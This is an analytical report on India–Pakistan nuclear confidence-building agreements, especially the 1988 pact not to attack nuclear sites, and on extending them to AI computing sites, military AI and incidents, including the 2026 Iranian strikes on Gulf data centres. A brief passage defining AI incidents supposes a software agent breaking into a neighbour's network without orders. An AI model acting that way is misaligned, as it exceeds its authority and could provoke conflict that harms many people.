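# Confidence-building agreements between regional nuclear rivals, and whether they can be extended to AI

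## What these agreements are and which are in force

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step rivals take to make their conduct more predictable to each other without giving up weapons. India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours that have fought repeatedly, have a few such measures. Every January they exchange lists of nuclear sites that neither may attack. They warn each other of ballistic missile tests, their armies talk over a telephone hotline, and in 2007 they promised to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Rival states have some comparable worries about artificial intelligence (AI), such as a strike on the data centres it depends on, a new military system that appears without warning, or a malfunction that looks like an attack. India and Pakistan have no known agreement on AI, so most of the evidence on whether their nuclear measures could be adapted to it comes from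 the nuclear agreements themselves.

Arms control limits the weapons themselves, whereas a state can enlarge its arsenal while honouring every CBM it has signed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads and the systems that deliver them. It also let each side confirm the other's numbers through on-site inspections and data exchanges, as South Asian Voices (2026), a Stimson Center journal, explained after the treaty expired. No agreement between India and Pakistan caps warheads or launchers. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) describes nuclear CBMs as complements to formal arms control, not substitutes for it.

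CBMs commonly take one of four forms. Communication measures let the two sides talk quickly, as India and Pakistan can through the line between their Directors General of Military Operations (the DGMO hotline). Notification measures have a state tell its rival about an activity, such as a missile test, beforehand. Information exchanges cover standing facts, such as the location of nuclear plants. Restraint measures are promises not to do something, such as the India–Pakistan promise not to attack those plants. Restraint measures come closest to arms control, but they govern what a state does with its forces without limiting their size.

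Whether the South Asian measures have worked depends a good deal on what one expects of them. In *What's the Future of CBMs in South Asia?*, Dalton (2016) compared the verdicts of four scholars. Arka Biswas judged the measures fairly ineffective at reducing tensions, and Sobia Paracha found their record unimpressive, especially in preparing the ground for resolving the conflict. Tanvi Kulkarni thought they had had limited success in preserving the status quo. Sitara Noor, the most favourable of the four, credited them with increasing communication and openness, and so lowering the risk of unintended escalation. Dalton was struck by how far the four differed over what confidence-building measures are for. He thought one way they could help was by "avoiding inadvertence", or keeping India and Pakistan out of a crisis that neither intended.

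That standard is modest but probably fair for agreements this limited. They do not address the growth of arsenals or the conventional military balance, and governments readily dismiss any proposal that might weaken their own deterrent. Dalton says this is why neither Pakistan's proposed "strategic restraint regime" nor India's offer of a mutual pledge against first use of nuclear weapons made progress. Even a small addition to an existing measure, such as extending the duty to announce missile tests to cruise missiles, has been hard to agree on.

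### The rivalry between India and Pakistan

The conflict dates from 1947, when Britain partitioned its Indian empire into India and Pakistan. Both claim Kashmir, and each holds part of it. The ceasefire line between the two parts is the Line of Control, which the two countries acknowledged in the Simla Agreement of 1972, after their third war. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. CENJOWS, an Indian military think tank, cites estimates by the Federation of American Scientists of around 180 warheads for India and 170 for Pakistan.

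India and Pakistan have roughly the same number of warheads, but India has a larger economy and larger, much stronger conventional forces. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, to deter an invasion that it might not be able to stop by other means, so it has declined to rule out using them first. India's stated policy is no first use, but remarks by some of its officials have cast doubt on whether it will keep that policy.

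Misjudgement is more dangerous because the two capitals are only about 700 kilometres apart, a distance a ballistic missile could cover in less than ten minutes. A government that detects an unexpected launch has very little time to work out whether it is a test, an accident or the start of a war.

The latest fighting ran from 7 to 10 May 2025. It followed an attack on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them Hindu tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist infrastructure inside Pakistan, and four days of shelling, air strikes, and drone and missile attacks followed. Scroll.in's *No nuclear signalling by Pakistan, US not involved in ceasefire talks* put the Indian dead at a minimum of 22 civilians and seven military personnel, while Pakistan reported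 dozens of deaths of its own. The firing stopped on 10 May under an "understanding" whose origin is still disputed. India's government told parliament that the two DGMOs had reached it directly and that no signed agreement followed, according to Daily Excelsior's *Pak DGMO Approached Indian Counterpart For Cessation Of Military Activities*, but President Trump claimed that Washington had mediated. Accounts of the nuclear side of the crisis also differ. Indian officials told a parliamentary panel that Pakistan had made no nuclear signals, yet that August Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still rejecting an Indian narrative of "nuclear blackmail" in its *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2025).

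### Which measures still operate

For some weeks in the spring of 2025, it was unclear whether the CBMs would survive. After the Pahalgam attack, India placed the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 river-sharing agreement, "in abeyance". ThePrint reported that Pakistan then claimed the right to do the same with every bilateral agreement, including Simla. A commentary in South Asian Voices (2025) treated these positions as conditional rather than as an outright withdrawal, but noted that either government would face few consequences, at home or abroad, for suspending such agreements.

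The same commentary cited a sign that Pakistan was still following procedure. Pakistan had issued a notice to airmen, a public warning to pilots, that indicated a missile test on 24 or 25 April, within days of the attack. This evidence is indirect, because the notice is separate from the message that one government must send the other. The evidence that the two governments still exchange nuclear lists is more direct. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, they exchanged lists for the thirty-fifth consecutive year, simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad, as Hindustan Times reported in *Hostile India, Pakistan swap lists of nuclear installations, prisoners*. They did so without any wider diplomatic process to support the exchange, and the newspaper dates their last sustained talks to 2008.

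On 7 August 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, confirmed in a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that "functional engagements" with Pakistan continued. Zee News quoted the four that he named: talks between the directors general of military operations (DGMOs), notice of ballistic missile tests, the exchange of lists of nuclear installations, and the exchange of lists of prisoners. In the same reply, he stated that relations could move ahead only in an environment free of terror, hostility and violence, according to Odisha Diary's *Relation with Pakistan can move ahead only in terror-free environment* (2026). The reply is one government's account, but a minister who was accusing Pakistan of terrorism in the same text had little reason to exaggerate cooperation with it.

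The 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents may have expired, but its legal status is unconfirmed. Article 8 of the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, which India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes, sets a five-year term and allows further terms only if both sides agree. India and Pakistan extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, when Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), gave the new term as 2017–2022. No announcement of a later extension has been found, though the two governments may have renewed it quietly, and the Stimson Center still counted it among the existing measures in May 2024. Jaishankar did not name the agreement, but that alone is weak evidence that it lapsed, because he introduced his four items with the word "including"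 and a duty to report accidents produces no routine activity to list.

Even when an agreement is working, the parties do not always follow its exact terms. In March 2024, Pakistan acknowledged that India had given notice of its first Agni-5 flight test with multiple warheads but complained that the notice fell short of the required three days, as The Week reported in *Pakistan urges India to comply with stipulated timeline of flight testing* (2024). The table lists the main bilateral measures.

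| Measure | Date | Duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMO hotline | Set up after the 1971 war | Direct contact between heads of military operations | Operating: Jaishankar named DGMO talks in August 2026 |
| 1988 agreement | Signed 31 December 1988, in force 27 January 1991 | No attacks on nuclear sites, with lists every 1 January | Operating: latest exchange on 1 January 2026 |
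| Agreement on military exercises | April 1991 | Advance notice of large exercises and troop movements | Unclear: absent from the August 2026 statement |
| Lahore memorandum | 21 February 1999 | Political undertaking to reduce nuclear risks | Partly carried out through the 2005 and 2007 agreements |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline | 2004 | Direct line for urgent contact | Unclear: no use in a crisis up to May 2024, by the Stimson Center's account |
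| Missile-test agreement | October 2005 | Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | Operating, with a Pakistani complaint of short notice in 2024 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement | 21 February 2007 | Immediate notice of serious nuclear weapons accidents | Unconfirmed: last announced term ended in 2022 |
| Consular access agreement | 2008 | Lists of prisoners every 1 January and 1 July | Operating: Jaishankar named the exchange in August 2026 |

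### Computing sites, military AI and AI incidents

The proposed extensions to AI concern three things, one of which is the computing site, a data centre with enough specialised chips to train or run advanced AI models. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and running a model means putting the finished model to work. A computing site draws a great deal of electricity and, like a nuclear plant, is large and fixed in place. Unlike a nuclear plant, it releases no radiation if damaged, and a single building may serve hospitals, banks and an air force at once. A site with both civilian and military users is called a dual-use site.

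Military AI is AI that armed forces use for surveillance, targeting, decision support, air defence or the control of uncrewed vehicles. It ranges from a program that sorts drone footage to one that selects a target. Much of it is software, which complicates any duty to give notice. A neighbour has some chance of detecting a ballistic missile test, but a software update can change how a drone behaves without changing how it looks.

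An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's error, misuse or unauthorised action causes harm or could be mistaken for a hostile act. For example, an air-defence program might classify an airliner as a missile, or a software agent might break into a neighbour's network without orders. The neighbour would see the effect but have to guess the intention. The 2007 agreement addresses a similar problem by requiring each side to act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation after an accident.

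### Four questions for every agreement

Readers can compare these nuclear measures with one another and with the AI proposals by asking what triggers the duty, what a state discloses, how the other side can check, and why each side gains by complying.

The trigger for communication may be a date, a planned act, an unplanned event or an official's judgement that a call is needed. The Indian and Pakistani record suggests that the type of trigger matters. A fixed date leaves a government almost no room to hesitate, and the two countries' annual exchange of nuclear lists has never lapsed. The Stanley Center calls the underlying agreement their most enduring confidence-building measure. Hotlines, however, depend on someone deciding to call. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* observed that the two states had several lines available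 when an Indian cruise missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022, but failed to use them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since handing over a list every New Year's Day is easier than explaining a stray missile.

Disclosure has to be specific enough to be useful but limited enough for a cautious military to accept. The nuclear lists give the latitude and longitude of installations, but neither government publishes the lists. The accidents agreement goes further by barring each side from sharing what it learns with a third party without consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is at stake.

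The nuclear agreements have weak provisions for verification. The Stimson Center scored four of them against nine criteria and found that none had a monitoring mechanism, though it considered one unnecessary for a hotline and thought each state could observe missile tests by its own means. A state that receives a list of sites can compare it with its own intelligence, but has no right to inspect a site or to demand that the other side add one to the list.

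These measures have no inspectors and almost no penalty for withdrawing, so they last only as long as both governments find them worth keeping. The missile-test agreement shows how even enemies can find a measure worth keeping. The testing state loses little by giving notice, because the launch would soon become known anyway, and the notice helps prevent a false alarm that the neighbour might answer with force. The testing state has as much reason as its neighbour to prevent that alarm, and at the next test their roles may be reversed.

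## The 1988 agreement not to attack nuclear sites

### From Osirak to the signing

In June 1981, Israeli jets bombed and partly destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor in Iraq. Pakistan's leaders feared that their own nuclear sites would be attacked next. Pakistan had lost its eastern half in a war with India ten years earlier, and its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, was close to the Indian border. In *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, Mehmood (2024) uses declassified documents, news reports and interviews, mostly with Pakistanis, to reconstruct the years that followed. Between 1982 and 1985, he writes, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb the enrichment sites, alone or with help from Israel or from the Soviet forces then in Afghanistan.

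Pakistan responded by threatening to do the same. At a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that Pakistan would answer an attack on the sites around Islamabad by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In September 1984, President Zia-ul-Haq said at a press conference that such an attack would start a larger war. Akhtar and Neog (2024) recount in *Through the Sands of Time* that Pakistan displayed its air power that year after hearing of a joint Indian and Israeli plan against Kahuta. Indians feared that Pakistan's new American F-16s could reach India's installations.

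The agreement began as a spoken promise. Zia had earlier offered India a no-war pact, and in 1985 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, reportedly proposed a narrower commitment not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The two men made that commitment at a joint press conference in New Delhi on 17 December 1985. Officials then held three main rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988 to turn it into a treaty. During this period, India staged Brasstacks, a huge military exercise that revived Pakistani fears of a strike. Akhtar and Neog think the exercise may have added political momentum, but note that serious consideration of an agreement had begun much earlier.

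The negotiators settled most of the draft in the first two rounds but were held up by a subclause Pakistan wanted on regular contacts to keep the agreement working. India called it redundant, since the two sides would already be exchanging coordinates every year. In the third round, in June 1988, the Indian delegates said their real worry was that Pakistan might use the contacts to bring in mutual inspections of nuclear facilities, an idea it had long promoted. The Pakistani delegates denied any such intention but gave way in order to finish the text. Their concession left the agreement without a forum for the two sides to discuss problems with it.

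Why India agreed is disputed. As the stronger military power, it might have preferred to keep the option of a strike. One explanation is that Indian leaders doubted they could destroy the whole Pakistani programme without suffering strikes on their own sites in return, and that tolerating it made India's own programme easier to justify abroad. Mehmood rejects this explanation, largely because of what Indian ministers told parliament. On the day of the pledge, the external affairs minister, B. R. Bhagat, said that its purpose was to reassure Pakistan and that India's policy on the Pakistani programme had not changed. His speech does not settle the matter, because a minister would have been unlikely to announce a tacit bargain over nuclear weapons.

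American aims are better documented. The Reagan administration encouraged the talks and, according to a National Security Council memorandum from the autumn of 1986, hoped to make the Gandhi–Zia pledge permanent and add an agreement against making, testing or transferring nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never reached that second agreement, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### What the text forbids

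The agreement has a preamble and three articles, and fits on two pages. Mehmood writes that Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister, signed it at their summit in Islamabad on 31 December 1988. But the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack* (1988), bears the signatures of the two foreign secretaries, K. P. S. Menon and Humayun Khan.

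Article I bans "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other country. The words "aimed at" make the ban depend on purpose. If a missile meant for an airfield went astray and hit a reactor, the state that fired it could plausibly deny having broken the agreement. The agreement also imposes no separate duty to take care when fighting near a nuclear site.

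The ban is otherwise broad. It does not specify any weapons, so it covers a bomb planted by a saboteur as clearly as one dropped from an aircraft. It also covers "encouraging" an attack and taking part "indirectly", which would include arming a militant group to carry one out. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, interprets the clause as covering proxy groups that a state encourages, but not groups that act on their own.

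The ban makes no exception for wartime or for sites that help the enemy's army, which makes it stricter than the law of war. The two 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only power stations among nuclear sites, and they set conditions under which even power stations lose protection. Akhtar and Neog call the India–Pakistan prohibition "unconditional and unqualified". They also note that the first Protocol urges states to make further agreements with each other to protect such sites, as India and Pakistan did about a decade later. After Osirak, states at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, had discussed a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities but reached no agreement.

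The second paragraph of Article I defines what the ban protects. It lists power and research reactors and plants for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing (the chemical recovery of plutonium and uranium from used fuel). It also covers any other installation with nuclear fuel or materials "in any form", and any establishment that stores significant quantities of radioactive material. The definition does not distinguish between civilian and military sites, although ThePrint and Dawn have described the agreement as being about civilian facilities. One theory is that, in the phrase "installation or facility", "installation" suggested military sites and "facility" peaceful ones, which let the drafters cover weapons programmes that neither government admitted to having.

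It is unclear whether the agreement covers weapons depots and unfinished sites. A depot that holds the cores of nuclear weapons contains nuclear material, so on a broad reading it is protected. Dalton points out that few such depots can have existed in 1988, and he finds it unimaginable that either country would report one now, when each side's planners probably have the other's depots high on their target lists. He also argues that India did not have to declare the plant it was rumoured to be building at Challakere until it contained nuclear material. Mehmood treats the status of unfinished sites as an open question. Israel's bombing of the unfinished Osirak reactor led Pakistan to seek an agreement, yet the text does not make clear whether such an attack is prohibited.

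By its plain wording, the agreement protects any site that meets its definition, even if the site is not on a list. Article I covers "any" nuclear installation or facility, and the duty to exchange coordinates is separate, in Article II. So if India knows that a building in Pakistan holds enriched uranium, it may not attack that building even if Pakistan never listed it. Mehmood, however, thinks the parties still need to discuss whether unlisted sites are legitimate targets.

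The agreement has no provision for verification, no procedure for disputes and no remedy for a violation. Its only mention of disagreement is a note that the English version prevails over the Hindi and Urdu ones. It also has no withdrawal clause and no expiry date, so the two governments have never had to agree to renew it, whereas they must do so for the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents.

Under Article III, the agreement enters into force on the day the two sides exchange instruments of ratification, but sources differ on when they did so. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), a copy of the treaty hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives December 1990. NTI's website overview, also titled *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, gives 1 January 1991. The most reliable date is 27 January 1991, because both governments use it.

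### The annual lists and their coordinates

Article II requires each government to report the location of its sites every year and "whenever there is any change". The yearly exchanges of lists began on 1 January 1992, and the one in January 2026 was the thirty-fifth. In each capital, the foreign ministry hands its list to a diplomat from the other country's high commission. The two handovers can be simultaneous, so neither government has to go first and hope that the other will follow. *Pakistan and India exchange lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2012), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts that year's handovers at 11.30 in Islamabad and noon in New Delhi, which is the same moment because Indian clocks run half an hour ahead.

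Both governments announce each exchange. Mehmood sees some value in the publicity because it lets each government show a hostile public at home that the rivalry has limits. The exchange went ahead in January 2002, during a long military standoff when other contacts were under great strain.

Only the 1999 lists are public, in a collection of diplomatic documents. Mehmood used them to work out how precisely the two countries reveal their sites. Map coordinates normally come in degrees, minutes and seconds, but the 1999 lists give only degrees and minutes. By his figures, a degree covers about 113 kilometres, a minute about 2 kilometres and a second about 30 metres. Rounding to the nearest minute can shift a site by roughly 1 kilometre either way, so he starts with a circle of 1 kilometre radius around the listed point.

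Mehmood adds that the listed point may be only the centre of a circle, 2 to 5 kilometres in radius, with the site somewhere inside it. Adding the 1 kilometre for rounding gives a total radius of 3 to 6 kilometres and an area of about 28 to 113 square kilometres. The larger area is three-quarters of his figure for the land area of Washington, DC. For some sensitive installations, he says, the two sides give only the coordinates of a nearby town.

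The rounding error follows from the format of the coordinates, and anyone with the 1999 lists can check it. The circle of 2 to 5 kilometres is harder to accept, because Mehmood does not explain where it comes from and it is not in the treaty. Without it, a list would narrow a site down to about 3 square kilometres. An analyst with satellite images could probably find a reactor in an area of that size, though perhaps not an underground store. The calculation also assumes that the 1999 lists are typical of other years, as Mehmood acknowledges.

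### Four criticisms and Mehmood's replies

Dalton complains that the agreement has become "merely symbolic". He accepts that it may have eased fears in the late 1980s, when both weapons programmes were small and secret. Since then both countries have tested nuclear weapons and expanded their arsenals, and he is almost certain that neither lists the places where it stores nuclear weapons or prepares them for use. According to Mehmood, critics who share this view also argue that fear of retaliation now protects the sites and that satellite images have made the lists obsolete.

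In reply, Mehmood points to diplomatic benefits. The signing opened a structured security dialogue that ran, with interruptions, until 2008. India and Pakistan later signed agreements on military exercises and airspace violations in 1991 and a declaration on chemical weapons in 1992. The agreement also helped both governments avoid American sanctions over their nuclear programmes and keep receiving American aid throughout 1989. As for satellites, they can miss a hidden or underground site, and photographing a site does not commit a country not to attack it.

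The point about aid, which concerns an immediate reward, is fairly persuasive. The claim that one agreement led to the next is weaker, because crises may explain the later ones better. According to a review of Dalton's proposal in South Asian Voices, most India–Pakistan confidence-building measures came after a crisis or conflict. Mehmood also quotes Iqbal Akhund, Bhutto's national security adviser, who remembered the opening of 1988 as promising but concluded that "in the end, it came to nothing".

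Mehmood presumes much of what he says about military practice. He writes that both armed forces "presumably" enter the listed coordinates into their missiles, guns and aircraft as places not to hit, and that ground commanders "presumably" receive briefings about them. He also says that the agreement has "ostensibly" encouraged both countries to spend less on air defences around nuclear sites. He cites no source for these claims, and he concedes that nobody can verify from public sources what the war plans contain. By his own calculation, a reactor may lie 6 kilometres from the listed point, so programming a missile to avoid that point does little good unless the missile avoids everything within 6 kilometres of it. He says more definitely that commanders must get formal permission from the political leadership before attacking a nuclear site. That is plausible, but he cites no order to prove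 it, and a government might well insist on the same rule without a treaty.

Other critics want the agreement to cover more. India has twice offered to extend it to cities and economic targets, and Dalton proposed adding large dams, whose collapse could also be catastrophic for civilians. This would only require inserting "and certain critical infrastructure" after the reference to nuclear facilities. Because India has 5,102 large dams on an international register and Pakistan has 163, he suggested that each country list an equal number, perhaps the 50 or 75 most important. He also wanted each side to warn the other of terrorist threats to the protected sites.

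Mehmood replies that a wider agreement would be impractical if it interfered with deterrence, and that trying to negotiate one could destroy the existing agreement. This is convincing for cities, which Pakistan wants to keep as possible targets because its conventional forces are weaker, but less convincing for dams. South Asian Voices raised the same concern about reopening an agreement that works, but accepted that naming such infrastructure poses little security risk, since its location is generally public. Akhtar and Neog attribute the agreement's long life to its narrow scope and fear that additions would make it too cumbersome to use.

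The complaint about uneven observance partly concerns the lists. In January 1992, days after the first exchange, United Press International quoted unnamed Pakistani sources who said that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed the report. Dalton found that Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently describe the lists as partial, and that some think each country has omitted a uranium enrichment plant. Dawn reported that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, but according to Mehmood, neither government has ever publicly accused the other of breaking Article II.

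Mehmood argues that even an incomplete list would not breach the agreement, because Article II does not explicitly require a complete one and so lets each government choose which sites to include. The wording gives little support for this reading. Under Article II, each party "shall inform" the other of the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities", terms that Article I defines in detail, and nothing in the sentence suggests a choice. Mehmood takes the reference to "any change" as permission to alter the list at will, but it reads more naturally as a duty to report new or altered sites.

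Official descriptions of the duty vary a little. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) said that each country must inform the other of installations "falling within its definition", which suggests that the list must be complete. The Lok Sabha's *Exchange of List of Nuclear Installations* (2015), the Indian government's reply to a parliamentary question, referred to installations "to be covered under the Agreement", which leaves slightly more room for selection. Mehmood says that the two countries have yet to discuss the principles for including and excluding sites, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the text already allows each to decide. An incomplete list is therefore probably a breach. Both governments appear to commit it, and both have good reason to tolerate it, since a formal protest from either would draw attention to the gaps in its own list.

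The last criticism is that the lists could help an attacker. Julian Spencer-Churchill of Concordia University put this to Mehmood in an interview. If one side believed it had a brief chance to destroy the other's nuclear forces, it could use the list to choose targets. Mehmood answers that such an attacker would need complete and precise information, and enough weapons to destroy every site before the other side could retaliate. The lists do not provide that information, because each country can leave out its most secret sites and give only approximate locations for the rest.

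This is a good answer to Spencer-Churchill, but it makes Dalton's criticism harder to refute. The gaps and vague coordinates that stop the lists from helping an attacker also make them less useful to a commander trying to avoid nuclear sites. Mehmood describes this as a balance between reassurance and deterrence and thinks it explains why the agreement has lasted. He may be right, though a longer and more exact list would protect more places.

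### Alarms and accusations since 1990

Mehmood found no verified case since 1988 of either country planning or carrying out a strike on the other's nuclear sites. He looked closely at two alarms, the first in January 1990, during a crisis over Kashmir. According to one account, Pakistan's foreign minister, Yaqub Khan, told his Indian counterpart, I. K. Gujral, that Pakistan would consider using its nuclear capability against the installations in Mumbai if Indian forces invaded. Yaqub Khan called the story "absurd", and Gujral described the meeting in his memoirs without mentioning such a threat. Gujral would have had little reason to protect Pakistan, so the story is probably false.

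The second alarm, in May 1998, was genuine, though there may have been no real danger of an attack. Early on 28 May, just before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its foreign ministry handed the Indian high commissioner a warning about the consequences of any attack on Pakistani nuclear sites. The ministry cited intelligence that India and Israel were preparing a joint attack. Both countries denied it, and the United States judged an attack unlikely. India's spokesperson said India would honour its agreements and named the 1988 agreement in particular.

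That reply shows one practical use of the agreement, which gave India a specific promise to repeat when Pakistan feared an attack. The episode also contradicts Mehmood's statement that the agreement "laid to rest" such fears. Pakistan had received seven annual lists by then, and its government still thought a raid was possible.

The four days of fighting in May 2025 led to a new accusation, this time of an actual strike. On 10 May, India said that it had hit the Pakistani air base at Sargodha. The nearby Kirana Hills have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) report in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that the hills contain entrances to underground facilities where Pakistan may handle weapons and missiles. Videos by local people suggested at least one explosion in the hills, though it did not seem to have caused any injuries or damage.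 Social media users soon claimed that India had struck a nuclear store and caused a radiation leak.

Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, India's director general of air operations, told reporters, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there," according to Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*. He also thanked the reporter who had raised the question for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation, and said India had not known. If he meant this literally, Pakistan's lists did not identify the site. But he may equally have been joking, and an officer in his position would have been unlikely to reveal the contents of a confidential list.

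An IAEA spokesperson said that, on the information available to the agency, there had been no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan, according to Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). Alt News showed in *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* that a document that seemed to show Pakistan admitting a leak was forged. This is good evidence against a leak, but it does not rule out an explosion. Kristensen and colleagues think any explosion may have been unintentional, partly because both countries played the incident down afterwards.

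If they are right, India probably did not break the agreement, since an accidental hit is not an action "aimed at" a nuclear site. It is also uncertain whether the hills meet the agreement's definition, which depends on whether they hold nuclear material. The incident still reveals a gap in the agreement. Pakistan has an important air base beside a site with a nuclear history, and the agreement has no rules for how India can attack the base without endangering the site.

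At a dinner in Tampa, Florida, in August 2025, Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, reportedly said that Pakistan could "pick off" Indian nuclear installations and would use ten missiles to destroy any dam India built on the Indus. The evidence is second-hand. StratNews Global's *Mullah Asim Munir Now Rattles Nuclear Sabre from U.S. Soil*, an article openly hostile to Munir, repeats an account in ThePrint, which had pieced the speech together from guests' memories. The organisers had barred guests from using digital devices, and nobody circulated a transcript.

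Even if Munir said it, the remark alone would not clearly violate the agreement, which forbids carrying out, encouraging or joining an attack but does not mention threats. But the remark would weaken Mehmood's December 2024 claim that neither country had threatened nuclear sites "explicitly or implicitly" since the agreement. The reported words about dams would fall outside the agreement because neither country has taken up Dalton's proposal. The two governments exchanged their lists as usual less than five months after the reported remark.

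The record does not show how much of this restraint is due to the agreement and how much to fear of retaliation. NDTV's *Explained* credits the agreement with keeping nuclear sites out of the May 2025 fighting and contrasts South Asia with Ukraine and Iran, where attackers have struck or endangered nuclear facilities. Unlike those two countries, India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and each could hit the other's reactors in return. They had also refrained from attacking each other's nuclear sites before 1988, despite several years of threats. The agreement may still have made restraint easier to maintain by turning it into a public promise.

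### A proposed extension to cyber-attacks

Mehmood thinks the two governments should add to the 1988 text without changing it, since they could lose the agreement if they renegotiated it in the present climate. He proposes a joint body to review how the agreement is working and a ban on disruptive cyber-attacks against nuclear sites. His main example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Similar software could wreck equipment at an Indian or Pakistani site, and an attacker might take the risk because the victim would struggle to prove who had sent it.

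The ban could take the form of a separate treaty or of an informal understanding that the 1988 agreement already covers digital attacks. The text supports the second option well, because Article I prohibits "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation and does not mention weapons. Malware designed to destroy centrifuges should therefore count. The article less clearly covers an attack that shuts down a power station for a day and leaves the machinery intact, because it prohibits only destruction and damage. An understanding between the governments could remove that doubt.

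Spying is a harder problem. Mehmood suggests that the two countries might agree to tolerate it as long as the intruder does not prepare for a disruptive attack. But the same hidden access to a plant's computers can serve both purposes, and the operators who discover it may be unable to tell which one the intruder intended. Mehmood also proposes a system for the two countries to report cyber incidents to each other. If trust improved, they could then share information about threats from third parties and identify the systems that each should protect first. India and Pakistan have adopted none of these ideas.

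## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Pakistan sought the 1988 agreement after Israel's bombing of Osirak showed that a state might attack a reactor. A comparable precedent for data centres came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Amazon has not said whether the buildings held enough specialised chips to count as computing sites, but the same law applies either way.

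### Strikes and outages from March to September

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire. Within two days it acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

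AWS divides its network into regions and each region into "availability zones", which are groups of one or more data centres kept apart so that a fire or flood should disable only one group. The strikes impaired two of the three UAE zones, and customers lost virtual servers, storage and databases, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. A Reuters report on GDN Online counted a dozen disrupted core services, while The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* put the total at roughly 60. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, lists the taxi and delivery platform Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay among the businesses affected. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, though the bank did not directly blame AWS.

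AWS's Bahrain region fared worse as the war went on. Drone activity disrupted it again on 23 March (The National, *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month*, 2026), and the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

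The strikes also affected plans for new sites. The UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. The British operator Pure DC paused all investment in the region after damage to one of its UAE facilities.

Iran widened its threats as the war continued. Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites linked to American technology companies, which it called legitimate targets. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) later warned 18 such companies, according to Ynet's *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants*. On 2 April, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain in retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians, according to China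 Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a partner of Amazon Web Services, but Dubai denied the IRGC's claim to have struck an Oracle data centre there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*.

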